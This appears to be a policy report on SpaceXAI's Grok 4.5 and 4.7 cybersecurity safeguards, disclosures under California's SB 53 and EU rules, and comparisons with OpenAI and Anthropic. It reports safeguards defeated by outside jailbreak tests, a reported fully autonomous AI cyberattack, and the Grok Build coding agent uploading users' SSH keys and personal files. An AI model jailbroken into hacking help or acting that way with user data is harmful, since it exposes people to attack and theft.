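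In July, SpaceXAI promised not to restrict Grok 4.5 "in any legitimate use case". The Grok 4.6 card, published 29 days later, omits that promise, and a policy the company adopted in September is hard to reconcile with it. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announces that selected cybersecurity partners will get invite-only access to the model's "red-team capabilities" for defensive research. Red-teaming means attacking a system to test its defences. If security researchers need an invitation, SpaceXAI must be withholding these capabilities from others whose work is just as legitimate.

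The change was probably sensible, because letting known defenders do more allows a company to be stricter with everyone else. With Grok 4.5, if a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang sent the same request, one refusal policy applied to both.

SpaceXAI also wrote that it had built Grok 4.7 with "an entirely new safeguard stack", two months after FAR.AI had found Grok 4.5's safeguards easy to defeat, but it did not link the two events. Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts on a new version of HackerBench, so the result can't be compared directly with Grok 4.5's 7.8%. In the post, SpaceXAI no longer gave a rate for mistaken refusals and said only that the model rarely blocks legitimate security work.

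Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* has a section on safety and cybersecurity, which the Grok 4.5 announcement lacks, so customers saw at least one safeguard figure on the day of release. It praises the model's defensive abilities without giving a score for them, and refers readers to an official model card for capability and safeguard results. Because Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, it is a much weaker guide to Grok 4.5 than Grok 4.6 is.

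### How OpenAI and Anthropic handled the same problem

OpenAI gives its models a risk level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) covers the first model OpenAI launched that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.5 Instant the same rating, with matching safeguards, and included a test on a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. The rating means that OpenAI judges the model's ability serious enough to require particular protections. SpaceXAI did not provide a comparable judgement for Grok 4.5.

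The GPT-5.6 system card is also much broader than SpaceXAI's. Its benchmarks and the UK AI Security Institute's simulations cover writing working exploits and attacking a network. SpaceXAI's only ability test in July covered neither skill. But that test, CyberGym, is a public benchmark with many tasks, and OpenAI's card does not include it.

Outside testing can make a company's decisions easier to question because it shows roughly what a model can do. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, yet OpenAI released a version to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, although the two models had similar abilities. SpaceXAI made the same choice as OpenAI with Grok 4.5, but without a published government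 test and with safeguards that proved far weaker.

Anthropic covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single system card, which SpaceXAI cites as its source for Mythos 5's CyberGym score. Anthropic also uses a kind of safeguard that SpaceXAI does not describe. According to All Things How, Anthropic deliberately reduced some of Opus 4.7's offensive cyber abilities during training, then added real-time checks that block high-risk requests. Switching off the checks would not restore the abilities lost in training. Opus 4.7's 73.1% on CyberGym may therefore partly reflect Anthropic's caution, and Grok 4.5's seven-point lead may overstate the difference in what the two companies could have built.

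Both rivals also had vetted-access schemes for security workers, but SpaceXAI had announced nothing similar when it released Grok 4.5. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications from people who do penetration testing, vulnerability research or red-teaming.

Applicants to these schemes have to reveal who they are and wait for a decision, and a volunteer who maintains an important library may find it harder to qualify than a large security company. SpaceXAI's later scheme is narrower still, because access is by invitation only and researchers can't apply. SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.5 to everyone on the same terms, which suited independent researchers as long as the model didn't refuse their requests. But it also meant that SpaceXAI couldn't relax its safeguards for a trusted defender without relaxing them for attackers too.

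## Legal duties and outside criticism

California law may have required SpaceXAI to publish a safety report on Grok 4.5 by 8 July, six days before the date on the model card. Whether the requirement applied depends mainly on how much computation SpaceXAI used to train the model, which the company has not disclosed. No authority appears to have ruled on the question or announced an investigation.

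### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report, which can be a model card, must give the website's address, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions.

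Large developers, those that earned more than $500 million with their affiliates in the previous calendar year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. They must publish that framework and comply with it. The law does not require outside testing, so a company that used no outside evaluators could meet that reporting requirement by saying so.

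A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Smaller developers don't face this penalty, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not specify whether a late report with several gaps is one violation or several, but either way the sum is small for a company the size of SpaceX.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what people worry about with a model that can hack. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Even then, expert-level help from the model is enough for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but for hacking the model has to carry out the cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or escape the control of its developer or user.

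A ransomware gang that used Grok 4.5 to write an exploit and then ran the attack itself would therefore probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. Even a complete SB 53 report could contain very little about such misuse. Autonomous attacks are no longer hypothetical, though. In July the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #77*, relayed a report from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that it had detected its first fully autonomous AI cyberattack on its systems.

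### Whether the law covered Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI clearly deployed the model on 8 July, when it began selling access. The company is almost certainly large enough for the additional duties, because its parent company SpaceX earns far more than $500 million a year. It remains uncertain whether Grok 4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train.

SpaceXAI probably had enough hardware to pass the threshold. According to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026), the company trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. If 20,000 of them each sustained 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate, they would pass the threshold in about 58 days. But SpaceXAI has not said how long the training lasted or how many chips it used at a time.

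A common rule of thumb gives another rough estimate of training compute: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of training tokens. In the card for Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, xAI refers to a "1.5T-scale model family", which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. SpaceXAI told the EU that it had trained Grok 4.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. At exactly 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. About 11 trillion tokens would cross it.

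That calculation assumes the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them. If Grok 4.5 used a tenth, it would need about 111 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. SpaceXAI's extensive reinforcement learning would add to the total compute, perhaps substantially. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold.

The EU figure can't narrow them much because it is only the top band on a form. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the same band includes an open model with three billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, training that model on 10 trillion tokens would take less than 1/500 of California's compute threshold.

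SpaceXAI's earlier conduct suggests that it expected SB 53 to apply to at least some of its models. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework in December, shortly before the law took effect, and xAI assessed Grok 4.20 under that framework the following April. But a company can follow a framework voluntarily. The duty to publish a report depends on the computation used to train each new model, so Grok 4.5 would not be covered just because an older model exceeded the threshold.

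Outsiders can't verify whether the law's definitions cover Grok 4.5. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. It told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models they cover.

Cursor's role adds a smaller uncertainty. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, but does not specify how two companies that train a model together should divide the duties.

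### What SpaceXAI had published

SpaceXAI's launch post was online on 8 July. Its EU summary of training data has the same date, though the company may have published it later. The table compares the contents of these two documents and the model card with the legal requirements. The last four items apply only to large developers.

| Required item | Launch post and EU summary | Model card |
|---|---|---|
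| Developer's website | Given | Given |
| Way to contact the developer | Postal address | None given |
| Release date | Given | Only the card's own date |
| Supported languages | Broad description of the training data | No list, though one test used six languages |
| Types of output | Text | Text, by implication |
| Intended uses | Given | Given |
| General restrictions on use | Not yet available in the EU | Usage policy, and a warning about high-stakes decisions |
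| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework | None | Biology, chemistry and cyber tests, with no mention of the framework |
| Results of those assessments | None | Scores, with a judgement about a threshold only for biology and chemistry |
| Role of outside evaluators | None | None mentioned for the risk tests |
| Other steps taken under the framework | None | Safeguards described, but not linked to the framework |

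SpaceXAI could argue that it had published most of the basic items by launch, if the EU summary was online that day and the law allows a report in several parts. The missing list of languages would then be a fairly minor omission. That argument doesn't cover the risk assessments, because neither launch-day document contains any. Another document might have contained them, but no coverage of the launch mentions one.

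If the law covered Grok 4.5 and no such document existed, SpaceXAI published its risk information late. The law required publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment and provided no grace period. Publishing the card on 14 July could make the violation less serious, which would affect the size of any penalty.

The card might also have been incomplete. The test scores are arguably the results of risk assessments, though xAI never called them that, and the description of safeguards could count as "other steps" on a lenient reading. The card also does not mention outside evaluators, which is harder to excuse because one sentence would have been enough. The law lets companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they normally have to describe and justify what they remove. xAI noted no redactions in the revised card, and the revision filled none of the gaps in the table.

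A large developer can also break the law by failing to follow its own framework. xAI's assessment of Grok 4.20 under the framework covered weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation of people. The Grok 4.5 card includes no test of harmful manipulation. This would matter legally only if the framework required such a test for Grok 4.5, and SpaceXAI may have run one without publishing it.

Critics had accused xAI of ignoring its own policy before. In the week that Newsom signed SB 53, The Information reported that xAI had violated its August 2025 safety policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, had pointed out the violation. The policy was voluntary then, but since January a large developer could face a penalty for a similar breach.

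SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" against jailbreaks looks open to challenge after FAR.AI's tests. But a case would be difficult to bring, because the claim concerned harmful requests in general rather than catastrophic risk specifically, and the law exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. SpaceXAI could say that it accurately reported its own test result.

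### The complaint and the official response

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI might have broken the law by failing to publish a transparency report alongside Grok 4.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The newsletter also covered Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, but did not mention the Grok 4.5 model card dated 14 July. The card does not resolve the complaint, which was about what SpaceXAI published at launch.

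Neither SpaceXAI nor California's attorney general appears to have commented publicly on the matter. The attorney general's silence does not clear the company, because the office could be investigating privately or could have decided the case wasn't worth pursuing.

The office did comment in February on an earlier complaint from Midas, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety. Midas said OpenAI should have had any unclear rules clarified before releasing the model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires very little, since a company can choose its own safety plan and then has to follow it and be honest about it.

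Midas made a further complaint about OpenAI in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The complaint against SpaceXAI is more basic, because the company launched Grok 4.5 with no published risk assessment at all.

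SpaceXAI sued in December over another Californian disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the case could also affect SB 53. SpaceXAI argues that the state is unconstitutionally forcing it to speak, that disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets, and that the law is too vague. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case went to a federal appeals court.

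The free-speech argument could do the most damage to other laws. If the judges apply "strict scrutiny", the most demanding constitutional test, and find that AB 2013 fails it, companies could use the ruling against almost any compulsory disclosure, including SB 53's transparency reports. Opponents of the suit told Transformer that SpaceXAI would probably lose. Even so, companies could interrupt transparency laws by repeatedly requesting injunctions while their models keep improving.

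*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Illinois has already gone further than California by requiring annual independent audits of AI developers. Outsiders can't settle the question about Grok 4.5's computation, but an auditor with access to training records could.

### EU duties and the delayed release

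The EU's rules for general-purpose models had been in force for almost a year when Grok 4.5 came out. According to the European Commission, they applied from 2 August 2025 and require every provider to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the law treats as posing "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce those risks. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Even if Grok 4.5 used only a tenth of its parameters at a time, training it on about 11 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach the EU threshold.

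SpaceXAI had forecast a mid-July release in the EU. Its training summary gives 14 July as the date the model went on the market there, and the model card has the same date. SpaceXAI has not explained the delay. It may have needed time to prepare documents for European regulators, which would fit the matching dates, but the training summary was apparently ready on launch day. The reason could also be commercial or technical.

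On the same form, SpaceXAI answered "No" when asked whether it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they are complying. Maynard takes this to mean that it had signed none of the Code. However, the question specifically mentions the Code's commitments on copyright, so the answer is consistent with xAI having signed only the chapter on safety and security, as it announced in July 2025 that it would.

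Signing more of the Code might not have given the public a fuller account of the model's hacking ability at launch. In Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, Farrell, a policy specialist at the think tank Pour Demain, noted that companies only have to publish model reports after deployment. He called the Code's public transparency section "underwhelming". California's requirements are stricter, at least on timing.

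SpaceXAI published a high-level summary of its training data for the EU while arguing in a California lawsuit that a law requiring such a summary threatened its trade secrets. This looks a little odd, though the two laws may require different details, and the EU form allows very vague answers. Maynard found no public reaction to the EU summary from the Commission or its AI Office.

### What commentators wanted to know

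Critics complained about the missing information before anyone had tested the safeguards. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter on new models, noted that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 without a model card. The company responded within a week, and after 14 July anyone choosing a model could at least see a CyberGym score and a refusal rate.

In *Notes on Grok 4.5*, Osmani had asked about the company's safeguards and its governance, meaning how it makes decisions about safety and who is responsible for them. Test scores alone could not answer those questions. Beyond hacking, he mentioned attention from regulators, users who would not adopt the model because of who owned it, and reports that Grok models had generated harmful content. Until he knew more, he planned to use Grok 4.5 for "fast, cost-sensitive, lower-stakes work".

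The card partly met Osmani's request about safeguards, though customers still couldn't tell which filters protected which product. It included almost nothing on governance, leaving out who had approved the release, what result would have stopped it, and whether anyone outside the company had seen the risk tests. Osmani's caution was still reasonable after 14 July, and FAR.AI's results gave him a better reason for it than he had when he wrote.

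GPT-5.6 Sol shows why outside evaluators matter. The Center for AI Safety reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for that model's cyber safeguards "within hours" when testing it before release. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch, which is consistent with FAR.AI's later failure to find a universal jailbreak. The first published outside attack on Grok 4.5's safeguards took place after customers already had access. If SpaceXAI commissioned an earlier outside test, disclosing it would have helped the company's case.

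Some of these shortcomings are common across the industry. According to the same newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index judged every frontier developer's safety practices inadequate and graded none above C+. But that is a poor excuse for omitting basic information that SpaceXAI could have published with very little effort.

### The Grok Build uploads

SpaceXAI was also criticized for a security problem in Grok Build, its command-line coding agent. Willison, a programmer and blogger, reported that running the tool in a folder could upload the whole folder to the company's cloud storage. One user who ran it in their home directory reported that it uploaded SSH keys, which give access to other computers, along with a password manager's database and personal files. Musk promised that the company would delete all the data users had already uploaded. SpaceXAI disabled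 the feature and released Grok Build's source code, which lets outsiders check what the tool sends but not whether the company has deleted the files. Willison had seen no official explanation for the uploads. This was a serious failure to protect customers' data, but it isn't evidence about Grok 4.5's hacking ability, because a coding tool can copy files to its maker's servers whichever model it runs.
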